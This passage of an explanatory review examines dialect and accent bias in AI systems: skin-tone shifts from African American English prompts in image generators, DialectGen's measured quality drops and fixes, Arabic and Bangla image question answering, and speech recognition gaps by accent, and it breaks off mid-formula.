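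The paper's appendix makes this explanation harder to accept. It lists completive "done" as common in both Ozark and Appalachian English, yet "done" had the second-largest shift towards darker skin. The appendix also lists a group of features that includes "finna" for those dialects, but the group includes other words too, so Ozark speakers may not use "finna" itself. The explanation could still hold if white Americans use "done" much less often than "ain't", but we can't tell that from a list of dialects. And since the result for double modals may be due to chance, the shift for "ain't" may be the only one towards lighter skin that needs explaining.

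Researchers could test the explanation directly using LAION-5B, an openly accessible collection of 5.85 billion captioned images that supplied part of Stable Diffusion's training data. They could search for captions containing each feature and score the skin tones of the people in those images. If the explanation is right, people in images with "ain't" in the caption should have lighter skin than those in images with "finna". This test wouldn't cover everything the generator learned, because its text encoder was trained separately on data that is not public.

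A second test would use prompts with features that are typical of Appalachian English but not of AAE, such as "a-hunting" for "hunting". These features should lighten skin tones more than "ain't" does. A third test would replace "finna" with an invented word of similar length. If the invented word also darkened people's skin, the model would be reacting to unfamiliar words rather than to AAE. Hofmann and colleagues used garbled sentences as a similar control in their text experiments, but *DrawL* has no such control.

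### How software measures skin tone

The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the Monk scale to cover the range of human skin tones better than the older Fitzpatrick scale. The Fitzpatrick scale sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to ultraviolet light, and it distinguishes lighter tones in more detail than darker ones.

On either scale, software estimates skin tone from pixel colours, which depend on the lighting as well as the person's skin. Image generators often add warm or dramatic lighting, which makes these estimates less reliable. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which lighting, camera and background moved a person's apparent tone by more than one step on the Monk scale.

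Balestri tried to remove these effects in an audit of two commercial generators, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. The audit software first evened out the contrast and corrected the colours, using the brightest parts of the background as a reference for white. It then located the face and excluded the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. Finally, it grouped the remaining pixels by colour, averaged the largest groups and matched the result to the nearest Monk skin tone.

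This method can't remove the effect of make-up. Women in the images often had blush or contouring on their cheeks, and Balestri thinks this partly explains why they scored as darker than men. In a dialect experiment, if AAE prompts produced more women wearing make-up, the average score would rise even if the model gave everybody the same complexion.

In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) did not use the Monk scale because they found its neighbouring tones hard to tell apart by sampling colours. Instead, they measured lightness on a continuous scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), along with hue and saturation. They also asked for a standard ID photo with a clean background in every prompt, which reduces differences in lighting, though they warn that shadows can still cause errors. A dialect test couldn't simply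 copy this step, because a long instruction in SAE would leave the prompt only partly in dialect.

Labelling people by race is not a good substitute for measuring skin tone. Mucher and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label every image, then compared a sample of its labels with their own. They measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.79 between two of the researchers and averaged 0.72 between those two and Gemini. Agreement on who looked Hispanic was much lower, at 0.46.

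People given the same race label can also differ in skin tone. Among people labelled as Black, average skin lightness was 31.5 in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and 50.1 in those from Google's Imagen 4 Fast. Generators can also rank differently by race label than by skin tone. Balestri's software labelled none of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black, compared with 38 of GPT Image's, but Gemini's people had darker skin on average.

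Measurement errors could have made the *DrawL* results too small or too large. Random errors shrink the measured difference between dialects. In the example with two tones, if the classifier misclassified 20% of people regardless of dialect, a true V of 0.272 would come out as 0.16. Systematic errors are more worrying because if a prompt with "finna" led the model to draw darker or warmer scenes, the classifier could score the same complexion as a darker one.

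Williams and colleagues report neither an error rate for their classifier nor a correction for lighting. Lighting alone seems unlikely to produce an effect as large as that of "finna", but it might well produce a V of 0.14. A better experiment would correct the colours for lighting and also have people score a sample of images without seeing the prompts. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) set a useful precedent in *Colorism in Multimodal AI* by comparing three models and 60 people on a set of Monk scale images before choosing a model to score their own images.

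### Current generators

Nobody appears to have repeated the *DrawL* experiment on a generator from 2025 or 2026, so the effect of dialect on the people in generated images is unmeasured in current models. Results from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is now four years old, can't substitute for that measurement.

Two later dialect studies addressed this question only in part. Kim and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts in five dialects and concluded that it was "largely dialect-agnostic", but they measured only how toxic the images were, not who appeared in them. Zhou and colleagues noticed that FLUX.1 [dev], an open model from 2024, drew darker-skinned people for "A man selling brinjal" (the Indian English word for eggplant) than for "A man selling eggplant", and gave the eggplant sellers more upscale surroundings. They observed this in example images but did not measure it, and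 they list a systematic study of such shifts as future work. The word may also have led the model to set the scene in India, which is different from giving darker skin to a person in an unspecified place.

Audits of newer generators make an effect of dialect plausible, because they show that other changes in wording affect the people depicted. Maurya and colleagues varied how prompts described the income of people in 210 occupations. All three generators they tested produced lighter-skinned people when the prompt described a high income, and the shift was larger in GPT-5 Image-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image than in Grok-2 Image. This is only indirect evidence about dialect, because income is part of a prompt's meaning and dialect isn't.

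The language of a prompt can also change an image even when the meaning stays the same. *SoS* (2026) compared images from prompts in different languages and found that Finnish prompts often produced images of snowy forests. One version of Stable Diffusion drew trees in over 68% of its images for Finnish prompts. Hindi prompts often produced saris, even in the model least affected by language on average. A dialect of English is a much subtler cue than a different language, so these results don't show how large a dialect effect would be.

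Balestri's audit gives a baseline for a new experiment. It used four prompts that mean nearly the same thing ("a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone") and generated 400 images from each with both GPT Image and Gemini. Software labelled 96% of the people as white. GPT Image's average skin tone on the Monk scale stayed between 3.4 and 3.9, while Gemini's ranged from 4.2 for "a human being" to 5.1 for "a person". The wording also affected gender, with GPT Image drawing men 99% of the time for "a human being" but only 28% of the time for "someone".

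An ordinary choice between two SAE phrases can therefore move Gemini's average by about one step. If an AAE prompt moved it by the same amount, a tester couldn't attribute the change to dialect without knowing how much other small wording changes move the average. *DrawL* compared each SAE prompt only with its AAE version. A new experiment should add a second SAE version of each prompt, and attribute to dialect only the amount by which the difference between SAE and AAE exceeds the difference between the two SAE versions.

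The effect could be weaker or stronger in current products than in 2022. A language model that rewrites prompts in SAE before the generator receives them might remove it, but the rewriter could also add details about people based on the user's dialect. A newer text encoder might understand AAE better, but in Hofmann and colleagues' text experiments, models that understood AAE better were not less prejudiced. Williams and colleagues have published their prompts, so a developer could measure the effect in its own product by generating about 14,600 images, or fewer if it tested only the features with the largest effects.

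## How well image and video models understand dialect

An image generator can also fail dialect speakers by drawing the wrong thing. The most detailed evidence comes from *DialectGen*, in which Zhou and colleagues replaced single words in prompts with dialect equivalents and measured how much less closely the images matched the request. Other researchers have run similar tests on models that answer questions about images, mostly in Arabic and Bangla.

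### From dictionary words to prompts

Zhou and colleagues started with 1,126 words from dictionaries of regional English. They removed words that could be derogatory and words with no equivalent in Standard American English (SAE), then matched each remaining word with an SAE synonym. Removing words without an equivalent helps separate dialect from cultural knowledge. A model that fails on "brinjal" can usually draw an eggplant but doesn't connect the Indian English word with it.

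GPT-4o then wrote scenes around each SAE word. Short prompts generally had six words or fewer, and long ones had nine or more. The researchers made the dialect versions by replacing only the SAE word, so "a large squid in an aquarium with colorful coral" became "a large sotong in an aquarium with colorful coral".

Two speakers of the relevant dialect checked each pair. The researchers recruited 17 speakers online and accepted only those whose dialect quiz results matched the dialect they said they spoke. A pair was kept only if both speakers agreed that the dialect prompt made sense, meant exactly the same as the SAE prompt and had no other reasonable meaning in SAE. This removed 35.9% of the 6,552 prompts and left 4,200, or 2,100 pairs. The dialect words all came from dictionaries, so without the check a developer might have blamed models for failing on many prompts that dialect speakers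 find odd or ambiguous.

The final prompts cover African American English (AAE), Chicano English (a variety many Mexican Americans speak), and British, Indian and Singaporean English.

### Calculating the drop

Zhou and colleagues tested 12 image generators and five video generators. They scored the results mainly with VQAScore, which is the probability that a model that answers questions about images will answer "yes" when asked whether a picture shows what the prompt describes. They compared all pictures with the SAE prompt, including those generated from the dialect prompt, so the scoring model didn't need to understand the dialect. This is fair because both prompts mean the same thing.

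The drop is the share of the SAE score that the generator loses when the prompt is in dialect:

$$\text{Drop} = \frac{S - D}{S}$$

Here *S* is the average score for pictures from SAE prompts and *D* is the average for pictures from dialect prompts. On short prompts, OpenAI's gpt-image-1 scored 88.62 in SAE and 65.47 in AAE, a drop of (88.62 − 65.47) / 88.62, or 26.1%. The paper describes calculating the drop for each pair and then averaging the drops, but its published figures match the formula above.

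The 26.1% figure is a drop in score, not the share of pictures that were wrong. The generator could have missed some words completely and drawn the rest perfectly, or drawn everything slightly worse. The paper doesn't break the scores down by word, and a developer would need that breakdown to fix specific failures.

The formula also gives models with lower SAE scores a larger percentage drop for the same loss in points. On short AAE prompts, the video generator CogVideoX lost 22.8 points, about the same as gpt-image-1's 23.2. But CogVideoX scored only 59.5 in SAE, so its drop was 38.3%. Developers should therefore publish the SAE and AAE scores along with the percentage drop.

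To check the VQAScore results, three people rated each picture in a 5% sample on a scale from 0 to 10. Across models, the drops in human ratings and in VQAScore had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

### Results by dialect, prompt length and model

The table shows the drop for seven of the generators. The single-dialect columns use VQAScore and short prompts, and the last two columns use human ratings averaged over all five dialects.

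| Generator | AAE | British | Chicano | Indian | Singaporean | Human rating, short | Human rating, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20% | 9% | 37% | 42% | 28% | 30% | 17% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 28% | 10% | 43% | 42% | 25% | 32% | 18% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 31% | 11% | 45% | 43% | 33% | 36% | 23% |
| DALL-E 3 | 19% | 4% | 42% | 32% | 26% | 27% | 12% |
| gpt-image-1 | 26% | 5% | 26% | 27% | 12% | 22% | 9% |
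| Cosmos-1 (video) | 22% | 10% | 26% | 27% | 17% | 25% | 18% |
| Wan 2.1 (video) | 53% | 31% | 44% | 53% | 55% | 48% | 33% |

Every model had a smaller drop on long prompts, probably because the other words gave more context. A generator that misinterprets "kicks" in a short prompt may still produce shoes when given "a little girl wearing a pair of stylish white kicks". People who type only a few words are therefore likely to have the most trouble.

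Scores fall further when a prompt contains more dialect words. Zhou and colleagues wrote 100 further prompts, each with two or three words that could be replaced with dialect words, and tested three image generators on them. One Indian English word lowered the scores by 33% to 37%, and two or three lowered them by 53% to 58%. The main test uses one dialect word per prompt, so it may underestimate the difficulty for people who use several.

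British English caused the least trouble for almost every model, which fits its larger share of public training data. Zhou and colleagues counted how often dialect words and their SAE equivalents appeared in LAION-2B, a collection of captioned images. On average, the dialect word made up 37% of the combined uses for British English, 9% for AAE, 7% for Singaporean English, 3% for Indian English and 1% for Chicano English. For words that also have an SAE meaning, such as "whip", the researchers read examples and found the dialect meaning in 26% of them for British English, 3% for AAE and none for the other three. The rarity of dialect words is an obvious explanation for the failures, but five dialects are too few to establish how closely rarity and failure are related, and the full training data for some of the text encoders isn't public.

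The paper's abstract gives a drop of 32.26% to 48.17% for state-of-the-art generators. That range doesn't cover every model tested, and it mixes two measures. The 32.26% is FLUX.1 [dev]'s drop by VQAScore, and the 48.17% is Wan 2.1's by human rating. By human rating, nine of the 17 models dropped by less than 32% on short prompts, and every model except Wan 2.1 did so on long ones. The drops for gpt-image-1 were 22% on short prompts and 9% on long ones.

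The two worst results, from Wan 2.1 and CogVideoX, may also depend on how the researchers ran these models. Video generators gradually turn noise into a picture over a series of steps. Because this takes a lot of computation, the researchers used only 12 steps for Wan 2.1 and 10 for CogVideoX, compared with 30 to 50 for the other video generators. Fewer steps usually mean poorer pictures, and both models scored low even in SAE.

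### Whether better generators narrow the gap

Image models that produce better pictures don't necessarily understand dialect better. Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, scored 76.5 on short SAE prompts and 60.7 on their AAE versions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, from 2024, scored 83.9 and 60.2. The SAE score rose while the AAE score barely changed, so the gap grew from 15.8 to 23.7 points.

OpenAI's image generators improved with each version. By human rating, the average performance drop on short dialect prompts fell from 39% in DALL-E 2 to 27% in DALL-E 3 and 22% in gpt-image-1. African American English (AAE) didn't follow this trend. DALL-E 3 scored 67.1 on short AAE prompts, the highest of any model tested, and the newer gpt-image-1 scored slightly lower. An average over dialects would hide this exception, which is a good reason to report each dialect separately.

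These models are now old. A December comparison by the software developer Meow Apps (2026) lists GPT Image 2.6 and Google's Nano Banana 2.1 among the leading generators. Nobody appears to have published *DialectGen* results for either. They may well do better than gpt-image-1, given the trend across OpenAI's models, but the AAE results make this uncertain.

It is also unclear how newer generators handle dialect grammar. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, AAE grammar barely lowered scores, whereas AAE words lowered them by 23% to 31% on the same prompts. Using both lowered scores only slightly more than using the words alone. However, some of the paper's examples of AAE grammar, such as "A fish big and fresh", don't look like AAE, which puts adjectives before nouns as SAE does. The results may therefore not apply well to the prompts people write.

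In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), rewriting questions with African American English grammar lowered text models' accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points. Image and video generators that use a language model to interpret prompts could have the same weakness, so a new test should vary grammar as well as vocabulary.

### Rewriting the prompt

The simplest fix is to have a language model translate the prompt into SAE before it reaches the generator. Zhou and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which scored 57.8 on dialect prompts. Translation by GPT-5 raised the score to 64.6, still well below the 77.9 that Stable Diffusion scored on the SAE versions.

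GPT-5 can often translate a dialect sentence correctly when that is its only task, so the small gain is surprising. The researchers' examples show several ways in which rewriting goes wrong:

- It can treat a dialect word as a spelling mistake. "A photo of the matha", which means a monastery in Indian English, became "a photo of the math".
- It can tidy up the sentence but leave the dialect word in place, as happened with "dai", an Indian English word for midwife.
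- It can choose the wrong meaning. In Singaporean English "a guy feeling blur" is confused, but the rewritten prompt asked for "a blurry guy".
- It can add details. "Two kids opening ang pow" should have become two kids opening red packets, but the rewriter mentioned Chinese New Year, and the generator added lion dances and fireworks.

Language models may perform even worse on smaller dialects. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) reports that open language models correctly defined only about 4% of words from the dialect of the German city of Mainz. A rewriter built on one of these models would have little chance of translating such words.

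Rewriting prompts also affects dialects differently. DALL-E 3's built-in rewriter reduced the drop on short Chicano English prompts from 42% to 27% but increased the drop on AAE prompts from 19% to 22%. When Zhou and colleagues applied the same kind of rewriting to Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and Wan 2.1, the AAE score fell in all three. Across all dialects, DALL-E 3's rewriter reduced the average drop, measured by human ratings, from 27% to 20% on short prompts and from 12% to 7% on long ones.

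DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 already rewrite users' prompts, and users typically can't turn this off. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) examined these rewriters in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. They submitted prompts such as "a living room in Italy" in the local language and found that the rewriters added stereotypical details, especially for non-Western countries. To check that the rewriters were responsible, they gave the original and rewritten prompts to two generators that have no rewriter and compared the pictures. The study covers countries and languages, not dialects, but the "ang pow" example suggests that dialect words could trigger the same behaviour.

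### Retraining the text encoder

Zhou and colleagues got much better results by retraining the text encoder. They kept a copy of the original encoder and trained the new one to give each dialect prompt the numbers that the original gave to the SAE version. Training minimises this quantity:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(1 - \cos\bigl(E_{\text{new}}(d_i),\, E_{\text{old}}(s_i)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

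Here *d* is a dialect prompt, *s* is its SAE version, *E* is an encoder's output and *N* is the number of pairs. The cosine is 1 when the two outputs point in the same direction, so *L* is zero when the new encoder's output for "a man selling brinjal" has the same direction as the old encoder's output for "a man selling eggplant".

This alone would teach the encoder that "whip" means car, even for users who want a whip. As safeguards, the researchers also trained the new encoder to keep its old output for prompts that use such words in their SAE sense. They also took 1,024 ordinary captioned photographs and trained the encoder to keep each caption about as similar to each photograph as before.

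The table compares VQAScores for the repairs to Stable Diffusion 1.5. The last column gives scores on SAE prompts containing words that mean something else in a dialect.

| Version | Dialect prompts | Ordinary SAE captions | SAE prompts with ambiguous words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8 | 75.5 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5 translates the prompt | 64.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
| Retrained image-producing part | 63.5 | 63.9 | 50.3 |
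| Retrained encoder, no safeguards | 78.0 | 67.1 | 46.3 |
| Retrained encoder, both safeguards | 77.7 | 74.8 | 71.2 |

With both safeguards, the dialect score rose by almost 20 points and nearly matched the original score for SAE. Scores fell by 0.7 points on ordinary captions and 1.7 on ambiguous words. These drops are uncertain because the researchers used only 50 ordinary captions and probably about 43 ambiguous prompts. Without the safeguards, however, performance clearly suffered. Training took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. The same approach raised the dialect score from 62.5 to 86.0 in Stable Diffusion XL and from 51.6 to 75.0 in Wan 2.1.

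The repair may not extend to words outside the training set. The 2,100 pairs came from at most 1,126 dialect words, so many words appear in more than one prompt. Zhou and colleagues used 80% of the data for training and 10% each for validation and testing, but they don't say whether they kept all the prompts for a word together. If they didn't, many of the words in the test were also in the training data. A developer could still use the method to fix known failures, but would have to keep adding words as people's vocabulary changed.

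### Questions about images in Arabic dialects

A model that answers questions about images can fail because it misunderstands the dialect or because it doesn't recognise what is in the picture. Kadaoui, Atwany and colleagues (2025) tested both abilities at once in *JEEM*, using 2,178 images from Jordan, the Emirates, Egypt and Morocco. Local speakers described each image in their own dialect and in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used across the Arab world. Other speakers read a description without seeing the image and wrote five questions about it in dialect, much as a blind user might question an assistant. This produced 10,890 questions with answers.

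One study tested GPT-4o and five open models that can handle Arabic. GPT-4 graded a sample of the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4o averaged 3.3 to 3.6, depending on the country, for how well its answers matched the image, and the open models averaged 1.4 to 3.0.

Native speakers also graded captions for 50 images per country. They gave GPT-4o's captions at least 4.4 for accuracy in Jordan, Egypt and Morocco, about the same as captions by people. In the Emirates, GPT-4o's captions scored only 3.2 for accuracy, while captions by people scored 4.5. For authenticity of dialect, its Emirati captions scored 2.2, compared with 4.9 for those by people. GPT-4, used as an automatic grader, also gave GPT-4o its lowest dialect grade in the Emirates, but its accuracy grade there didn't stand out. GPT-4's caption grades correlated with the human ones at no more than 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement, so a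 developer shouldn't rely on an automatic grader alone.

*JEEM* can't show how much of the Emirati problem is due to dialect, because each country has its own images. GPT-4o mistook Omani halwa, a Gulf dessert, for a different sweet. Jordanian, Egyptian and Moroccan annotators, who are fluent in their own dialects, also misidentified it, so unfamiliarity with the dessert could explain the error. The test also has no Modern Standard Arabic version of the questions to compare the dialect scores with.

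### Separating dialect from cultural knowledge

Keeping the image the same and changing only the language isolates dialect better. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 9,990 images from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Each image came with one true statement and two plausible false ones. For a picture of a khanjar, a traditional dagger, one false statement was that it showed a ceremonial sword. Models judged each statement true or false in English, Modern Standard Arabic, Egyptian Arabic and Levantine Arabic.

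The researchers wanted to know how often a model that accepts the true statement also accepts a false one. They call this the counterfactual hallucination rate:

$$\text{CFHR} = \frac{A - B}{A}$$

Here *A* is the share of images for which the model accepts the true statement, and *B* is the share for which it also rejects both false ones. If a model accepts the true statement for 90 images out of 100 and also rejects both false ones for 72, its rate is (90 − 72) / 90, or 20%.

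A low rate can mislead if a model rejects nearly everything, so the last three columns of the table give *B*, calculated from the published figures. The dialect results are averages for Egyptian and Levantine.

| Model | CFHR, English | CFHR, standard Arabic | CFHR, dialect | All right, English | All right, standard Arabic | All right, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 10% | 14% | 17% | 84% | 76% | 73% |
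| Gemma-3-27B | 19% | 30% | 32% | 76% | 65% | 63% |
| Fanar-Oryx | 12% | 14% | 15% | 83% | 64% | 60% |
| AIN | 14% | 55% | 79% | 80% | 43% | 20% |

Most of the first three models' drop in score comes from switching from English to Arabic. Switching from standard Arabic to a dialect lowers their scores by only another 2 to 4 points. AIN, a model trained specifically for Arabic, is the exception. In dialect it accepted 97% of the true statements but rejected only 38% of the false ones, so it answered "true" to most statements.

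Even a 2-point loss on dialect questions might partly come from slightly awkward translation. GPT-4.1 translated the questions into both dialects, while a different system produced the standard Arabic. People rated samples of the translations 4.7 out of 5 for standard Arabic and 4.4 for each dialect.

The instructions given to a model also affect how often it hallucinates. Asking for a justification after the answer cut AIN's hallucination rate in dialect from 79% to 43%. Asking for reasoning before the answer raised Fanar-Oryx's rate from 15% to 39% but lowered Gemma's from 32% to 24%. Developers should therefore test a model with the same instructions that the finished product will use.

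*Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) also kept the images fixed and found that cultural knowledge mattered more than dialect. It tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 1,152 images, asked in standard Bangla and five regional dialects. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 61.2% in standard Bangla to 58.9% in dialect, and other models had similar drops. Accuracy varied much more by subject, and with step-by-step reasoning, models averaged 77% on food and 36% on films and media.

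Dialect lowered caption scores more than answer scores. GPT-4.1-mini's caption score fell from 56.2 out of 100 in standard Bangla to 41.4 in dialect. But captioning requires a model to write in the dialect as well as understand the request. Part of the fall could also come from the automatic grader, which the researchers checked against human experts only in standard Bangla. Qwen3-VL-8B's caption score barely fell in dialect, but it was only about 41 in standard Bangla. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) likewise warns that a small gap can mean a text model does badly in every variety.

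Small losses on dialect prompts, like changes in skin tone, need to be compared with the effect of ordinary rewording. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and other models often changed their answers after a harmless rephrasing. Random changes should partly cancel out, since some wrong answers become right. The Bangla losses were statistically significant and in the same direction for the models reported, so they probably aren't just noise.

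Larger models narrow the gap in some model families. Mousi and colleagues found that larger versions of Qwen3-VL hallucinated less, with the clearest improvement in Arabic, while Gemma 3 improved little beyond its middle size. The evidence on the newest models compares languages rather than dialects. In *MInfoVisQA* (2026), which tests models on questions about charts, GPT-6 Astra lost about 3 points and MiniMax-M3 about 11 when the chart's language changed, even when the answer needed no translation.

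## How speech models respond to accent and dialect

A user's accent can cause a model to get the words of a spoken request wrong, answer less accurately or assess the speaker differently. Researchers have strong evidence that speech recognisers make more mistakes with some accents and dialects. Evidence that accent changes a model's answers or its assessment of the speaker is newer, and the studies partly conflict.

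### How accent reaches the part that forms judgements

In the older design, a speech recogniser transcribes the user's words first, so the text model never receives the audio. Accent can change the answer only by causing transcription errors.

In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of transcription errors at the British bank NatWest. They collected spoken financial questions from people with different British accents and passed them through a recogniser and then a language model, which had to call the right banking tool with the right details. The language model did this less accurately when the recogniser got more words wrong, with a correlation of −0.93 (−1 would be a perfect negative relationship). The error rate could still mislead, because it counts a wrong filler word, which does no harm, the same as a wrong digit, which can change a payment.

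A speech language model uses a speech encoder to turn a recording into lists of numbers instead of a transcript. A language model then processes these numbers along with its instructions. The numbers can reflect pronunciation, pitch and pace as well as words. When the system assesses a job applicant, the same language model interprets what the applicant said and writes the assessment, so an accent can change the assessment even if the model recognizes every word correctly.

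Speech encoders represent some groups' speech less well than others'. In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) trained a transcriber on the output of each layer (processing stage) of eight encoders. The transcriber was too simple to add much bias, so they attributed differences between groups to the encoder. It made more errors on speech from non-native speakers and children from the earliest layers, and the gap generally grew in later layers as overall accuracy improved. Training the encoders further on transcription raised accuracy but barely changed the gap, even when the training method was designed to make the results fairer.

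An encoder trained only on French recordings showed the same pattern for non-native speakers of English, so a shortage of accented English in the training data can't be the whole explanation.

### How to calculate word error rate

Researchers usually measure recognition with the word error rate (WER):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of words the recogniser replaced, *D* is the number it left out, *I* is the number it added, and *N* is the number of words the person said.

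A speaker of African American English might say "they walking too fast", because the dialect allows "are" to be left out. If the recogniser transcribes this as "the walk in too fast", it has replaced two words and added one. That is three errors in four spoken words, so the word error rate is 75%. The rate can exceed 100% if a system adds enough words.

Word error rate doesn't measure how much an error matters. If a speaker says "They walking too fast", the transcript "They are walking too fast" has an error rate of 25% because of the added "are", although the meaning is intact. The transcript "They walking too far" has the same error rate but changes the meaning.

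### Recognition gaps from 2020 to 2026

In 2020 a team at Stanford tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the systems got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the samples from Black speakers and fewer than 2% of those from white speakers. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, note that the gap was as large when both groups said identical phrases. This suggests pronunciation mattered more than vocabulary or grammar. The figures are six years old, so they can't replace tests of today's products.

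*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent evidence on whether progress in speech recognition has closed accuracy gaps between accents. It tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, comparing a standard accent in each set with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points, between Irish and standard southern British English, to 26 points, between Vietnamese-accented and mainstream US English in readings from *The Little Prince*.

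The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. The gap for Irish English then grew again with the latest releases, and the newest system, from November 2025, returned to the 9-point average. In L2-ARCTIC, a collection of second-language English speech, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented speakers still had a gap of 10 points.

These gaps are for the worst accent in each set, so most speakers would see smaller ones. On English sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, the error rate of Meta's MMS model was 65 points higher than that of the system released before it. A newer system can therefore be much worse for a particular accent, and a developer can't rely on the previous version's results. But the systems had different purposes, and Meta built MMS to cover more languages, so the results don't show that the best recognisers have stopped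 improving.

Standard tests would often miss such a decline. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations in the technical reports on these systems, and only 12 of the evaluations considered a variety of accents. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen had an error rate of about 5% on a public leaderboard, but nearly twice that for speakers with Cantonese and Nkore accents.

Metzger and colleagues did not test AAE. The newest detailed results for that dialect come from Mojarad and Tang, who ran five freely available recognisers on 10,036 stretches of speech from interviews with 223 African American speakers. They studied two features of the dialect: leaving out "is" or "are", and dropping the last consonant of a cluster, as in "tes'" for "test".

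When speakers left out "is" or "are", all five systems had a higher error rate across the whole stretch of speech. Some of these errors may come from a recogniser adding the missing verb. Dropping a consonant mostly affected recognition of that word and raised the overall error rate significantly in only one system. When both features occurred together, their effects added up but did not appear to multiply.

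Larger or better-trained versions of a speech recogniser made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors caused by each dialect feature did not consistently shrink.

The result for dropped consonants is less certain because software labelled them. Its labels matched one human annotator's on 64% of words and another's on 41%, while the two annotators matched each other on only 60%. Labels this unreliable tend to hide real effects. The recognisers are also small or old. The newest type was Whisper, OpenAI's open recogniser, tested in a very small version. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) cites an error rate of 52.8% for wav2vec 2.0, another older open model, on speech from the same collection of interviews. Current commercial products probably do better, but these studies can't show how large their gap is.

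Other tests find gaps that an overall average would hide:

- *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) reports that substantial gaps remain for six English accents, including Scottish and Singaporean, on newly collected recordings.
- *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) found that Whisper always identified Midwestern American speech as English but did so for only 61.4% of Malaysian-accented speech. A recogniser that picks the wrong language has little chance of transcribing the words.
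- *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a test of speech understanding, found that accuracy on the Sichuan dialect of Chinese fell from 80% to 62% in heavy noise, while Cantonese stayed fairly stable. A test in a quiet room would have missed most of this problem.

### What recognition failures cost users

Error rates also leave out what people do to avoid errors. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson. When a voice system failed, 83% repeated themselves, 27% imitated the voice assistant's way of speaking, and half stopped using the technology. In Atlanta, 58% said they changed how they spoke. One Gulf Coast participant described putting on "my white voice" for Siri.

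Many participants blamed themselves even though they knew the systems weren't built for people like them. An Atlanta participant said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." In an earlier study, *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) similarly found that recognition errors made African American users feel othered.

The survey can't show how common these experiences are. Liang and Wassink recruited people through flyers, advertisements and word of mouth, and those with bad experiences may have been keener to take part. The survey also had no comparison group of SAE speakers, who sometimes have to repeat themselves too. But the answers reveal a problem with measuring error rates from a product's own usage data. The data will make people who change their accent for the machine seem easy to recognize, and will leave out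 people who have given up using it.

Some recognition errors can have serious consequences. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 studies, describes automated job interviews in which recognisers transcribed second-language speakers less accurately. It also cites higher error rates for accented speech in medical dictation, where errors can include wrong drug names and doses.

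### Accuracy on spoken questions

A speech language model might recognise the words and still answer less accurately. Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, tested this with 400 multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Korean. They gave nine models 28 versions of each question, 11,200 in total, using seven accents, a male and a female voice for each accent, and two orders of the answer options.

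The table shows accuracy for one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over the two voices from the published figures.

| Language | Accent | Original option order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | American | 81.0% | 79.1% |
| English | British | 81.1% | 77.6% |
| English | Indian | 80.3% | 78.8% |
| Chinese | Beijing | 64.8% | 62.8% |
| Chinese | Northeastern | 64.6% | 59.5% |
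| Korean | Seoul | 63.4% | 62.0% |
| Korean | Jeolla | 62.5% | 59.8% |

Switching from English to Chinese or Korean lowered accuracy far more than switching accents did, and reversing the order of the options lowered it for every accent. Accuracy was slightly lower for the two regional accents, Northeastern and Jeolla, than for the standard ones, but gaps this small could be chance.

Equal accuracy doesn't mean that a model gives the same answers, because errors on different questions can balance out. Wei and colleagues therefore also measured how scattered a model's answers to each question were:

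$$H = -\sum_{o} p(o)\log_4 p(o)$$

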